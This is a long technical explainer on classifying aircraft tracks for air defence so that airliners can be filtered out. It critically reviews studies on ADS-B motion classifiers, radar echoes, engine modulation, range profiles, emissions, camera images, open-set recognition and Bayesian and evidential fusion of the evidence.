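All six methods did better than a random ranking, which would put about 98 per cent commercial tracks in each half. The neural network did best, but its top half still contained about 950 tracks that were not commercial, which a filter that removed the whole half would have wrongly dismissed. The best and worst methods differed by only 0.41 percentage points. Since such different methods performed almost equally, the features or the labels probably limited performance more than the choice of method did.

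The meaning of "commercial" is also unclear. Zhao's stated goal was to identify commercial flights, but the conclusion describes the task as telling whether an aircraft is military. The school's ADS-B data included a military flag, which probably supplied the labels. If so, private jets and light aircraft counted as commercial, and the test does not show whether any method can separate them from airliners. The data had about 333,000 commercial tracks in a day (98 per cent of 340,000), roughly three times the daily number of airline flights worldwide in 2025. This also suggests a broad label, though some tracks may be fragments of longer flights.

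Testing on the day after the training period is realistic in one way, since a classifier in service always works on later data. But it is also an easy test, because airlines repeat much of their schedule from day to day and many of the test flights would have closely resembled training flights. The result does not show how well the methods would work in another season, or after a war had closed the usual routes.

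### Why the researchers preferred rules

Soar-RL came fifth out of six for accuracy, but Zhao argued that a rule-based system can more easily absorb new knowledge and can adapt to a new environment because it keeps learning as cases arrive. Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm added in a 2021 poster, *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XAI)*, that the rules can include existing knowledge and rules of engagement. The software can also show which rules led to a classification. In their example, it raises an alert on an object because it is flying low and slowly, which an operator can check at a glance.

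Trust was another reason. In *Modeling Large-Scale Warfighter Cognitive Reasoning and Decision-Making Using Machine Learning*, Zhao and Kendall (2019) proposed that a software assistant should learn gradually from a human, so that people come to trust it as it improves.

The 2019 comparison doesn't show that these sensible aims require Soar-RL. A decision tree, at least a small one, also produces a chain of conditions that an analyst can follow, and the tree in the test scored slightly higher. Learning in service also needs someone to supply the right answer. Operators would often find out what an aircraft was if they investigated it, but rarely if the filter had dismissed it, so the system would get little correction for wrong dismissals.

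### The RIMPAC trial

The 2021 poster also describes a trial on data from RIMPAC 2020, a multinational naval exercise held near Hawaii that August, where warships with the Aegis combat system recorded tracks of airborne objects. Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm ran these tracks through the model they had developed on ADS-B data. Moving the unclassified prototype to the classified exercise data took them a few weeks.

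The team also tried few-shot learning, which adapts a model using only a handful of new examples, and used the system to look for anomalies. They connected the system to a tactical display, which showed each alert with a confidence level and a reason. This went further than the 2019 test by showing that the software could take in a warship's own tracks and present its results in a form that a crew might use.

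The poster does not report how accurate the model was in the trial, how many tracks it classified, how many airliners it recognised, or how often it raised a false alert or missed a military aircraft. The team concluded that the model had the potential to reduce operators' cognitive load, but they reported no measurements of it. An exercise would have been a good place to make these measurements, since the organisers know which military aircraft are taking part. The Naval Postgraduate School's list of Zhao's publications runs to early 2025, and the later titles are on subjects such as logistics, war games and acoustic sensing.

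### Other tests

Other researchers have reported results that look easier to judge, because they give an accuracy for each aircraft or track. The most recent is Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, published in July. The figures measure different things:

| | Strohmeier and colleagues | Dästner and co-authors | Bhutia and colleagues |
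|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Airliner, business jet, small utility aircraft, surveillance aircraft, fighter, tanker, trainer, military transport | Civil, military | Airliner, small civilian aircraft, civilian helicopter, military helicopter, bomber, fighter, small drone, air-to-air missile |
| Data | Real: 182,325 flights by 6,014 aircraft | Real: ADS-B tracks, 1 to 3 per cent of them military | Simulated: 500 tracks of each type, each 20 seconds long |
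| Test | 20 per cent of aircraft held back | Five rounds, each holding back a different fifth of the data | 20 per cent of tracks held back |
| Result | Up to 88 per cent of aircraft correct | 60 to 70 per cent correct in each class | 88 per cent correct for type, 93 per cent for intent |

Strohmeier and colleagues classified each aircraft using data from many flights, which is easier than classifying a single track. For each of 12 kinds of measurement, they recorded how often the aircraft's values fell into each of ten ranges. Accuracy was 61 per cent with no minimum number of flights per aircraft, passed 80 per cent with a minimum of five and 85 per cent with 30, and reached 88.1 per cent with 50. They settled on 30, and their random forest then correctly classified 86.7 per cent of the aircraft held back for testing.

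Recorded flights in the background sample lasted 78 minutes on average, so 30 flights would be about 39 hours of flying. An air-defence crew usually has only minutes. The method also needs the aircraft's broadcast address to link its flights, even though the classifier does not use the address. If an aircraft is not broadcasting, the method would have only its current track.

The same project included a test closer to the work of an airliner filter. Strohmeier and colleagues took 1,066 aircraft that were missing from the public registers and ignored any classification with a confidence score below 0.5. The random forest labelled 316 of them as airliners. The researchers later looked these up and found that 305 were airliners and 11 were large business jets. So 96.5 per cent of the airliner labels were correct, but the threshold left nearly half of the 1,066 aircraft unclassified. That is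 a sensible trade-off for a filter, because an unclassified aircraft stays on the list. However, the classifier identified no fighters, tankers or military transports in this group, so the test reveals little about how often it confuses those aircraft with airliners.

Dästner and co-authors obtained the weakest figures, although their question was close to Zhao's. They first trained a random forest on speed, altitude and rate of climb or descent. Similar aircraft overlapped too much to separate, so they merged airliners and business jets into one jet class. This made the classes easier to distinguish, but a filter using the merged class could not tell an airliner from a private jet.

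Separating military from civil aircraft was harder. The rare military examples were repeated during training so that the much more common civil aircraft would not dominate. The best amount of repetition changed with the test sample, which suggests that the result was unstable. Adding a map of past military activity made the result more stable, but the classifier still recognised only 60 to 70 per cent of each class. These per-class figures are more informative than a high overall accuracy, because software that labelled every aircraft civil would be right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on the same data without recognising any military aircraft.

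### How far to trust the simulated results

Bhutia and colleagues addressed the shortage of time by dividing each 20-second track into one-second pieces, classifying each piece and carrying the result forward to the next. They used both motion and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. The three classifiers scored between 74 and 81 per cent separately. Combining them by evidential reasoning, which can assign belief to a group of types as well as to a single type, raised the score to 88 per cent.

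The scoring generously counted a preferred answer of "bomber or airliner" as correct for either type. That answer is cautious, and in combat it is much safer than calling a bomber an airliner. However, a filter could not use it to dismiss a track, so 88 per cent overstates how often the system would determine whether an aircraft was an airliner.

The simulated aircraft are also unlike real ones. Airliners, bombers and small civilian aircraft fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half an airliner's normal cruising speed, while civilian helicopters can reach 200. An airliner's minimum turn rate is 0.05 radians per second, enough to complete a circle in about two minutes. Taken literally, these settings mean that no simulated airliner flies straight. The system might do better on real cruising traffic, because high speed and straight flight help make real airliners easy to recognise,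 but it might also do worse, because it has never been exposed to real traffic.

The 93 per cent score for intent shows how well the software reproduced the researchers' rules, not how well it recognised what a pilot meant to do. Bhutia and colleagues assigned the correct answers by rule, from the type of aircraft and whether it was "attacking". They defined an attack by geometry, such as the aircraft closing the distance while pointing towards the observer. The classifier received much of the same information as input, and a plain decision tree also scored 93 per cent. An ordinary airliner whose route happened to lead towards a fighter could meet the conditions for an attack and count as suspicious.

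The team also added random noise to the test data. At a noise strength of 0.5 on their scale, accuracy fell to 82 per cent for type and 81 per cent for intent. They acknowledge that the method assumes one target at a time and does not model cooperation or deception.

### From broadcasting aircraft to silent ones

All the classifiers trained on real flights learned from aircraft that were broadcasting. Airliners nearly always broadcast, so the data represent normal airline traffic well, but the military examples are less representative. Strohmeier and colleagues note that relatively few fighters carry ADS-B, and the 921 fighters in their data had only 6,918 recorded flights in total. At most 230 of those fighters could have met the 30-flight minimum. The remaining flights are likely to be routine ones on which the crew wanted air traffic controllers to see them, whereas an aircraft on an attack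 would probably not broadcast and might fly quite differently.

Recording more data won't fully solve this. Zhao and Kendall, writing about war games, note that there is usually little or no data on an opponent's intentions and actions, because the opponent hides them, and that the data that do exist are often misleading. They recommend generating examples from physics and military expertise. The results then depend heavily on the simulator, as the helicopters in Bhutia and colleagues' work show.

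Rare kinds of flight are hard to learn even when the aircraft broadcasts its position. In *Classifying ADS-B Trajectory Shapes Using a Dense Feed-Forward Neural Network*, another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Gingrass (2020) used a neural network to sort tracks into nine shapes, including straight lines, loops and figures of eight. The network classified 71 per cent correctly, mostly because it was good at straight tracks. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses members of a class or wrongly adds others, was 0.86 for straight tracks, 0.14 for figures of eight and zero for parabolas. Gingrass left out more than 7,000 other tracks that fitted none of the nine shapes, but a filter in service would have to deal with such tracks too.

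Military transports are a different problem because they may fly just like airliners. A military Airbus A330 carrying troops between two airports may take the same route at the same height as the airline version, and more training examples would not help tell them apart. In Strohmeier and colleagues' test, transports were especially prone to errors. They were often mistaken for business jets and vice versa, as both make irregular trips between less common airports. A crew that wanted to pass for an airliner could also copy its speed, height and route.

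Switching from ADS-B broadcasts to radar adds errors. ADS-B messages include the aircraft's velocity, but many radars must calculate speed and heading from successive positions. If a radar detected an airliner every ten seconds, with a typical position error of 300 metres in each direction, the speed calculated from two successive detections would typically be wrong by about 42 metres per second. The error would fall to about 1.4 metres per second if the positions were five minutes apart.

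Averages therefore become more accurate as the track gets longer, but totals of absolute changes can become less accurate, because errors to the left and right add up instead of cancelling out. Over those five minutes, false changes of heading could total more than 360 degrees, or a full circle, for an airliner flying straight. Tracking software smooths out much of this error, though the amount varies between systems. A classifier trained on clean broadcasts would still need retraining, or at least testing, on tracks from the radar it will use.

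Waiting five minutes for a longer track lets an aircraft flying at 230 metres per second travel another 69 kilometres. Zhao's features can be recalculated at any moment, but the 2019 results do not show how accuracy changes as a track grows. Bhutia and colleagues report results from early in a track, but only for simulated tracks lasting 20 seconds. Accuracy still needs to be measured after one, five and ten minutes of real radar tracking. If the classifier needs ten minutes to recognise an airliner and an operator can do so in two, the filter will save very little work.

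## Recognising aircraft from radar echoes, emissions and images

An aircraft can copy an airliner's route, height and speed more easily than it can change its size or engines. Sensors can measure such physical features without the aircraft's cooperation, and the results may support or contradict an airliner label. NATO had a long history of studying this problem, but its *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998) described rapid, reliable identification at a weapon's full range as still a challenge.

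| Signature | What the sensor measures | Range and viewing angle | Sensor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo strength | How strongly the aircraft reflects radar | Any range at which the radar can track; varies greatly with angle | None beyond normal tracking |
| Engine modulation | Frequencies that turning blades add to the echo | A strong echo, mostly from ahead or behind | A dedicated dwell of tens of milliseconds or more |
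| Range profile | Echo strength at successive distances along the aircraft | Less than full detection range; any angle, preferably a known one | As little as one pulse |
| Emissions | Frequency and timing of the aircraft's own radar and radio signals | Often beyond radar range, if the aircraft is transmitting towards the receiver | No radar time, but possibly a long wait |
| Image | Outline, engines, markings or heat | A clear line of sight | Typically seconds to point and focus, for one aircraft at a time |

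### Echo strength

Radar cross section expresses the strength of an echo in square metres. The power that returns to the radar falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft twice as far away returns one-sixteenth as much. The radar measures the distance, so it can correct for this. The corrected strength depends on the aircraft's size, shape and materials, the radar's frequency and polarisation, and the viewing angle (Rawat, Sharma and colleagues, *Review of Recent Trends in Sensing Methodologies and AI Techniques*, 2026).

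The viewing angle causes most of the difficulty, because reflections from different parts of the aircraft reinforce or cancel each other and a slight turn changes their total. A standard model from 1960 treats the aircraft as many reflectors of similar strength. Under this model, the chance that the strength of a single echo falls below x is 1 − e^(−x/m), where m is the average strength.

Suppose an airliner's radar cross-section averages 40 square metres and a fighter's averages 4, and a filter uses a threshold of 13 to separate them. About 28 per cent of the airliner's echoes would fall below the threshold, and 4 per cent of the fighter's would exceed it. Averaging ten independent echoes would cut the first error rate to about 0.2 per cent and make the second negligible.

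In real echoes, the average itself depends on which side of the aircraft faces the radar. Rawat and colleagues note that most simulations vary only the horizontal angle, but a real aircraft also pitches and rolls, which hides some strong reflectors and reveals others. Radar receivers may also automatically turn down strong echoes from nearby aircraft, which distorts the measurement.

Echo strength is more useful in combination with motion. In the 1990s, Tillman and Arabshahi, in *Development and Performance Analysis of a Class of Intelligent Target Recognition Algorithms*, combined it with altitude, velocity and distance from the nearest base to sort aircraft into fighters, large bombers, helicopters and vertical take-off combat aircraft. Sumari, Asmara and Syamsiana (2025), in *A new method and information system based on artificial intelligence*, apply machine learning to speed, altitude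 and radar cross section. Their aim is to identify "black flights", aircraft that have switched off their IFF or ADS-B. They also put the military radar picture and ADS-B data on one display so that operators can decide sooner how to respond.

Combining echo size with speed and height makes sense, because a fighter cruising at an airliner's speed and height usually still has a smaller echo. The combination won't separate an airliner from a military transport of the same size. A persistently weak echo is good evidence against an Airbus A330, but a strong one is only modest evidence for it, because a small aircraft can carry reflectors that enlarge its echo.

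### Turning engine blades

A jet engine's blades move towards and away from the radar as they turn, which shifts the frequency of their echo and produces extra frequencies on either side of the airframe's echo. The spacing of these frequencies depends on the number of blades and how fast they turn, so it can reveal the type of engine.

A fan with 36 blades turning 4,000 times a minute makes about 67 turns a second, so blades pass a given point 2,400 times a second. This produces lines 2,400 hertz apart in the spectrum of the radar echo. That spacing alone does not give the blade count, because the rotation speed changes with the throttle. Small differences between blades can add fainter lines about 67 hertz apart, which show the rotation speed. Dividing 2,400 by 67 then gives about 36, the number of blades.

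An ordinary long-range search cannot record this pattern. A radar that waits for echoes from 300 kilometres away before sending the next pulse can send at most 500 pulses a second, but capturing frequencies up to 2,400 hertz on both sides of the main echo takes at least 4,800. At that rate, an echo from more than about 31 kilometres away arrives after the next pulse has gone out, so the aircraft's distance becomes ambiguous. This ambiguity is acceptable briefly for an aircraft the radar is already tracking, but the radar has to interrupt its search.

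The radar must hold its beam on the aircraft for at least 15 milliseconds to separate lines 67 hertz apart. Doing this once for each of 90 airliners would take about 1.4 seconds, and weak echoes would need longer. Rawat and colleagues write that the method requires a high pulse rate, a strong echo, a narrow beam and either long dwells or frequent updates. They conclude that these requirements limit its use on conventional radars that track aircraft while scanning.

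The radar beam must also reach the engine blades. It can do so through the intake from ahead or through the exhaust from behind, but from the side the engine casing hides most of them. Even a perfect reading identifies only the engine. An A330 tanker has the same kinds of engine as the airline version, so the method can show that an aircraft is not a fighter without showing that it is in airline service.

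### Range profiles

A high-resolution range profile divides the radar echo into short steps of distance. Seen from ahead, an airliner might produce peaks from its nose, engine intakes, wing roots and tail. The length of each step is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. A bandwidth of 320 megahertz gives steps of about 47 centimetres, so the length of a 37.6-metre Airbus A320 spans about 80 steps.

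A profile is quick to collect. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a study of recognition under jamming, notes that radar imaging has to combine echoes over a longer period. But dividing the echo into steps makes each part weaker. If the A320's reflection were spread evenly over 80 steps, the aircraft would have to be at about a third of the distance for each step to be as strong as the undivided echo. In practice a few strong points reflect most of the energy, so the loss is smaller.

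*Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests aircraft recognition against a jammer that records slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back to create false targets. The study used 5,661 measured range profiles of the A319, A320, Boeing 737, Boeing 777 and Bombardier CRJ900. Cutting out the jammed slices leaves ghost peaks in the profile, so the neural network has a second input showing how the same cuts would distort the echo of a single ideal point.

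The network identified 97.3 per cent of profiles correctly under the kinds of jamming used in training, and 89.0 per cent under six settings absent from training, where the next best network scored 81.8 per cent. The network distinguished the A319 from the A320 more than 89 per cent of the time, although they differ mainly in length, with the A320 less than four metres longer. However, the researchers appear to have applied every jamming setting to the same 5,661 profiles, so the tests with unseen jamming did not use unseen aircraft.

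These results show that radar can distinguish one airliner from another, a finer distinction than a filter needs. Because all five types in the measured data were civil, the results do not show whether radar can distinguish airliners from everything else. The team also tested six mainly military types, including the F-16 and B-2, but only in simulation and as a separate set.

*Teaching large language models to see in radar* (Bi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the gap between simulation and measurement. The measured data covered an Antonov transport, a Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna Citation business jet, and the simulated data covered 12 aircraft types. One of the classifiers tested was a support vector machine, a conventional method that draws boundaries between types. With 20 examples of each type, it scored 97.8 per cent on simulated profiles and 84.4 per cent on measured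 ones.

The researchers mainly tested whether a general language model could recognise aircraft without special training. They reduced each profile to a list of the positions and heights of up to ten peaks, and grouped examples seen from similar angles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, scored only 56.7 per cent on the measured aircraft with 20 examples per type. Random guessing among three types would score about 33 per cent.

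#### Finding the viewing angle

Profiles change with the viewing angle because the radar measures length only along its line of sight. A rod 64 metres long, about the length of a Boeing 777, would appear 37.6 metres long if its axis were 54 degrees from that line, the same length as an A320 seen from straight ahead. Wings and engines make a real profile more distinctive, but different aircraft can still look alike from some directions.

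Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, tested the effect of also giving a classifier the aspect angle. They used measured profiles of ships and radar data on military vehicles. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points on average. For one set of 100 ships, their best network's accuracy from a single profile rose from 64 to nearly 74 per cent.

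In service, the radar has to estimate the angle from the object's track, which it can do by subtracting the beam's direction from the direction of travel. With these estimates, the same network scored about 67 per cent on single profiles, keeping only part of the gain. Sequences of profiles gave scores above 90 per cent on these ships, but Brient and colleagues warn that the network may have relied on differences in the angles from which the radar recorded each ship.

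Wind complicates this for aircraft because it can push them sideways. An airliner flying at 230 metres per second through the air in a 50-metre-per-second crosswind must point its nose almost 13 degrees into the wind to stay on course. That offset is several times the ship study's typical error in estimating the angle. An air-defence system could correct for it using the kind of wind estimate already used in some flight-plan checks.

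Decoys can also imitate a target's radar echo. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *P-SER*, describe groups of reflectors that produce a few strong peaks resembling those of a ship. When it is unclear whether an object is a ship or a reflector group, their software examines how each strong peak scatters the radar signal. A filter might need a similar check for decoys that imitate airliners.

### The aircraft's own emissions

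Airliners transmit with weather radars, radio altimeters, transponders and voice radios. A receiver can measure the frequency of these signals and, for radars, the length and spacing of the pulses. The signal travels only one way, so a receiver can often pick it up from farther away than a radar could detect the aircraft. But a weather radar points mainly forward, and a receiver cannot identify an aircraft that isn't transmitting.

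A signal from a fighter's targeting radar would be strong evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner. A weather radar signal is only weak evidence that it is one, since military transports also carry weather radars. The receiver also has to match the signal to the correct track. At a distance of 200 kilometres, a one-degree error in measured direction makes the position uncertain by about 3.5 kilometres to either side. In dense traffic, another aircraft's signal could therefore be matched to an airliner.

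Military aircraft usually identify a signal by comparing it with a library of known ones. The limits of this approach appeared during F-35 patrols near NATO's eastern border in 2022. In *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026), a US Air Force wing commander recalls that his jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system, even though intelligence had reported one there. He thought the system might have been operating in a mode reserved for war. The F-35 flagged the signal, and personnel on the ground updated the jet's library.

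#### Project Overwatch

In a flight test from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI model aboard an F-35 identified emitters, the sources of radar or radio signals. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the aircraft, announced the test on 23 February and calls the work Project Overwatch. The model resolved ambiguities between emitters and showed the pilot an independent identification. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw results from both the existing system and the new one.

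In a test flight, the F-35's own computers ran a model to identify unknown contacts, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight.

Lockheed Martin also says the model improved the pilot's situational awareness and helped the pilot decide faster. The company published no measurements of either effect, and no figures for how many emitters the model identified correctly or how often it disagreed with the existing system. Lockheed Martin funded the project itself, without a specific Air Force contract, and describes integration into the F-35 as only a possibility.

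Retraining "within minutes" is only one step in the update process. Trevithick points out that the total time needed to collect the data, process them and return an update to the aircraft is unknown. Breaking Defense reports that the US Air Force unit that updates signal libraries can already do so within hours for a growing number of systems, although older aircraft may wait months.

Overwatch identified emitters rather than airliners. Trevithick says it was meant to find hostile air defences, and most of their radars are on the ground. A similar model could perhaps learn to recognise the weather radars that airliners carry, but it would need separate training data and a separate test in civil traffic.

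### Camera images

A photograph can show the number of engines, the shape of the tail and sometimes the airline's markings, but it shows less detail the farther away the aircraft is. If each pixel of a telephoto camera covers an angle of 10 millionths of a radian, it covers half a metre at 50 kilometres and two metres at 200. An A320 seen from the side would then be about 75 pixels long at 50 kilometres and 19 at 200. Seen from straight ahead at 50 kilometres, its fuselage would be about eight pixels wide.

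Haze can degrade the image even when no cloud is in the way. Thermal cameras work in the dark and can help in fog, but they don't show the colours of an airline's livery. Rawat and colleagues also list the delay in processing high-resolution video as a weakness. Their review deals mainly with drones, which are harder to photograph at long range than airliners.

Saeed, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition*, found errors in the public collection of overhead images of military and civil aircraft that they used for training. As many as ten aircraft types were mislabelled as "airliner", and the C-40, a military version of the Boeing 737, was confused with several other aircraft. Some identical images also appeared in both the training and test sets.

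The researchers attribute classifiers' perfect score on one version of the collection to these faults. On a less noisy version, the score fell to 0.84. Twelve specialists, including pilots, then helped the team clean the data. An airliner filter trained on the original labels could have learned to dismiss military aircraft, and a test on the same labels would have counted those dismissals as correct.

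### When the right answer is "none of these"

Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of types, so they label an aircraft that isn't on the list as whichever known type fits best, however poor the fit. This is called the open-set problem. For example, Sun and colleagues' network has five airliners on its list, so it would label an F-16 as one of those five. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) says that a classifier for drone radio signals must correctly identify the types it has learned and assign every other type to an extra class called "unknown".

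A classifier can give one type a high confidence score even when the aircraft resembles none of the known types. Many classifiers convert raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. If three known types have raw scores of 1, −2 and −2, the usual formula gives the first about 91 per cent, which means only that the first type fits much better than the other two.

Saeed and colleagues used distance instead. Their neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which serves as its position in a many-dimensional space. Training compares a starting image with another of the same type and one of a different type. The penalty is d(same) − d(different) + 1, or zero if that is negative, where d is the distance from the starting image. This moves images of the same type together and pushes other types at least one unit farther away.

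The researchers then stored five example images of each known type. For a new image, the software finds the five nearest examples and averages their distances. If the average reaches a set threshold, the software labels the aircraft "novel". Otherwise the five examples vote on its type. Here are two invented aircraft, with a threshold of 1.2:

| | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the five nearest examples | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 |
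| Average distance | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| Types of those examples | Four A320s, one Boeing 737 | Three A320s, two Boeing 737s |
| Answer without a threshold | A320 | A320 |
| Answer with the threshold | A320 | None of these |

The team set the threshold using 22 known types and five that it treated as novel. It then tested the system on 16 more types that the network had not seen in training. The software stored five examples of each of 13 types, which then counted as known, and the other three remained novel. The best network had an F1 score of 0.936 for separating known from novel aircraft and 0.861 for naming the type.

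For the novel aircraft alone, however, the F1 score was only about 0.72. This figure matters more for a filter, because a novel aircraft mistaken for a known airliner could be wrongly dismissed. The test also used images taken from above, so it does not show how the method would perform on pictures from a fighter or a ground camera.

The threshold suited a different purpose. Saeed and colleagues chose the value that maximised the share of novel aircraft detected minus the share of known aircraft wrongly called novel, which gives both shares equal weight. Suppose one threshold detects 90 per cent of novel aircraft and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of known ones, while a stricter one detects 99 per cent and wrongly rejects 20 per cent. Under their rule the first is better, with a difference of 85 points against 79. The second might be better for a filter, because it lets through a tenth as many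 novel aircraft, though it leads to more needless checks.

Saeed and colleagues also treat known types as friends and novel types as foes, which confuses type with allegiance. Under this rule, a newly introduced airliner would be labelled a foe and an enemy fighter seen many times would be labelled a friend. In an airliner filter, "none of these" should mean only that the track is not filtered out. A threshold also cannot catch a military A330 that looks just like the airline version, because its image would lie close to the stored examples.

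Researchers have applied similar ideas to radar. *NHPL*, a method for range profiles, compares each new profile with a typical pattern for each known class, and recognised unknown classes better than earlier methods on measured data. But rejecting unknown types remains harder than sorting known ones. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained several methods on seven classes of object in radar images, and all of them performed worse once unknown classes appeared. Methods that sorted the known classes better also tended to reject unknown ones better.

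Once someone has identified a new type, the classifier has to learn it. Training only on the new examples can leave a neural network unable to recognise old types, and the old data may no longer be available. Wang and colleagues keep most of their network shared and add a small new part at each update. Their method was on average about two percentage points more accurate than the next best, with no more than a third as many parameters. They worked with ships and reflectors, so an air-defence version would still need testing after each update on every airliner type it could already recognise.

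## Combining the evidence and deciding which tracks to dismiss

A filter may have a matching flight plan, airliner-like motion and a strong radar echo for the same track. It has to combine them into a probability that the track is an airliner, then decide whether that probability is high enough to dismiss the track. NATO's standard for combining the evidence, STANAG 4162, relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence arrives. The standard's 2009 edition, since replaced, was *Identification Data Combining Process*.

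### Bayes' rule on one track

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often airliners produce the evidence divided by how often other aircraft do. In the invented air picture of 100 aircraft, 90 are airliners, so the odds start at 9 to 1. Suppose that 95 per cent of airliners have a broadcast and flight plan that match the radar track, and that 1 per cent of other aircraft do. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises the odds to 855 to 1. If a motion classifier accepts 90 per cent of airliners and 10 per cent of other aircraft, acceptance by the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 7,695 to 1.

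A missing match is also evidence. Only 5 per cent of airliners lack a match, compared with 99 per cent of other aircraft, so a missing match has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and cuts the odds that the track is an airliner from 9 to 1 to about 0.45 to 1. If jamming blocked the signals from half the airliners, the ratio would be about 0.5 and a missing match would be much weaker evidence.

Military systems usually need more than two classes. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how Airbus applies the NATO process. Each source has a table giving the probability of every possible report for each class of aircraft. The system takes the row for the report it has received, multiplies it class by class with the rows from other sources, and weights the result by the "Force Mix Ratio", which is the base rate, or share, of each class that planners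 expect in the area.

Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, tried an early version in a German control and reporting centre, using simulated and live data. They found that imprecise starting probabilities caused no problem as long as the sensors were well understood. But the live data did not match what the specifications suggested, and only intensive testing could produce good settings. They did not report how often the prototype identified aircraft correctly.

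### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each class. Suppose a second radar follows the same aircraft, and its motion classifier also accepts the track. Both radars observed the same flight, so if the first classifier misidentified another aircraft as an airliner, the second probably would too. If 99 per cent of the airliners that passed the first classifier also pass the second, and so do 90 per cent of the other aircraft that passed the first, the filter should multiply the odds by only 1.1 for the second result, rather than by 9 again.

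| Evidence used | Odds that the track is an airliner | Chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Broadcast and flight plan | 855 to 1 | 1 in 856 |
| Motion as well | 7,695 to 1 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Second radar, wrongly treated as independent | 69,255 to 1 | About 1 in 69,000 |
| Second radar, counted correctly | About 8,465 to 1 | About 1 in 8,500 |

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for how much less sources are worth when their errors are correlated. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones.

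Their own study was about language models, but its invented reports also show the effect of counting each source only once. Three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source carried as much evidence as 3 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.70 and 1.27 at intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 when they were copies. Counting them once is therefore exact only for copies and otherwise discards evidence. An airliner filter can tolerate undercounting evidence that a track is an airliner, because the result is a needless check, but undercounting evidence that it is not could cause a wrong dismissal.

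Networks make double counting easier, because one measurement can reach a unit by two routes. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) shows that reusing a shared measurement raises the probability of the leading class too far. According to Bodenmüller, data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identity, so the receiving unit cannot assess the basis for it. He prefers that units exchange the likelihoods from each source, which would also make repeated evidence easier to find.

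In *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), the operator had to notice, for example, that two intelligence reports quoted the same source. That could work for a few difficult tracks, but it is hard to imagine it working in air surveillance, where Krüger expects hundreds of tracks to need classifying every hour (*Gradual vs. Binary Conflicts in Bayesian Networks Applied to Sensor Failure Detection*, 2015).

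Even a flight plan match and a motion classifier's result may not be independent, because "not an airliner" covers very different aircraft. In the example, 1 per cent of other aircraft match a flight plan. If these are all military transports flying ordinary routes, they will probably all pass the motion test, rather than the one in ten assumed. If they do, the combined likelihood ratio is 85.5 instead of 855, and the chance that the track is not an airliner is about 1 in 770, ten times higher than calculated.

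The remedy is to put transports and fighters in separate classes, which the NATO process allows as long as every aircraft belongs to exactly one class. If transports then pass every test as often as airliners do, the evidence cannot distinguish the two, and the calculation correctly leaves the odds of transport versus airliner at the base rates.

### Evidential reasoning

A strong radar echo may show that an aircraft is large without showing which large type it is. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, explains that a Bayesian system would spread the weight of such evidence evenly over the possible types. Evidential reasoning (Dempster-Shafer theory) assigns the weight to the group as a whole. It can also leave some weight uncommitted to represent ignorance.

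Suppose the echo puts a weight of 0.8 on "airliner or transport" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while the broadcast puts 0.7 on "airliner" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of weights and gives each product to the types that both statements allow:

| | Broadcast: airliner (0.7) | Broadcast: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo: airliner or transport (0.8) | Airliner, 0.56 | Airliner or transport, 0.24 |
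| Echo: uncommitted (0.2) | Airliner, 0.14 | Uncommitted, 0.06 |

The belief in "airliner", meaning the weight that supports that type alone, is 0.70. Its plausibility, meaning the weight that does not rule it out, is 1.00. A cautious filter would use the belief and treat the chance of a wrong dismissal as up to 0.30.

The method can mislead when sources contradict each other. Suppose a receiver then detects what looks like a fighter's radar, with a weight of 0.9 on "fighter" and 0.1 uncommitted. About 85 per cent of the combined weight now falls on impossible pairs, such as an airliner that is also a fighter. Dempster's rule discards these and rescales the rest, leaving 0.45 on "airliner" and 0.35 on "fighter", so "airliner" still leads despite the conflict. Yager's rule instead moves the contradictory weight to "uncommitted", which would then hold 0.85. Under either rule, an airliner filter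 should treat a contradiction this large as a reason to keep the track on the list.

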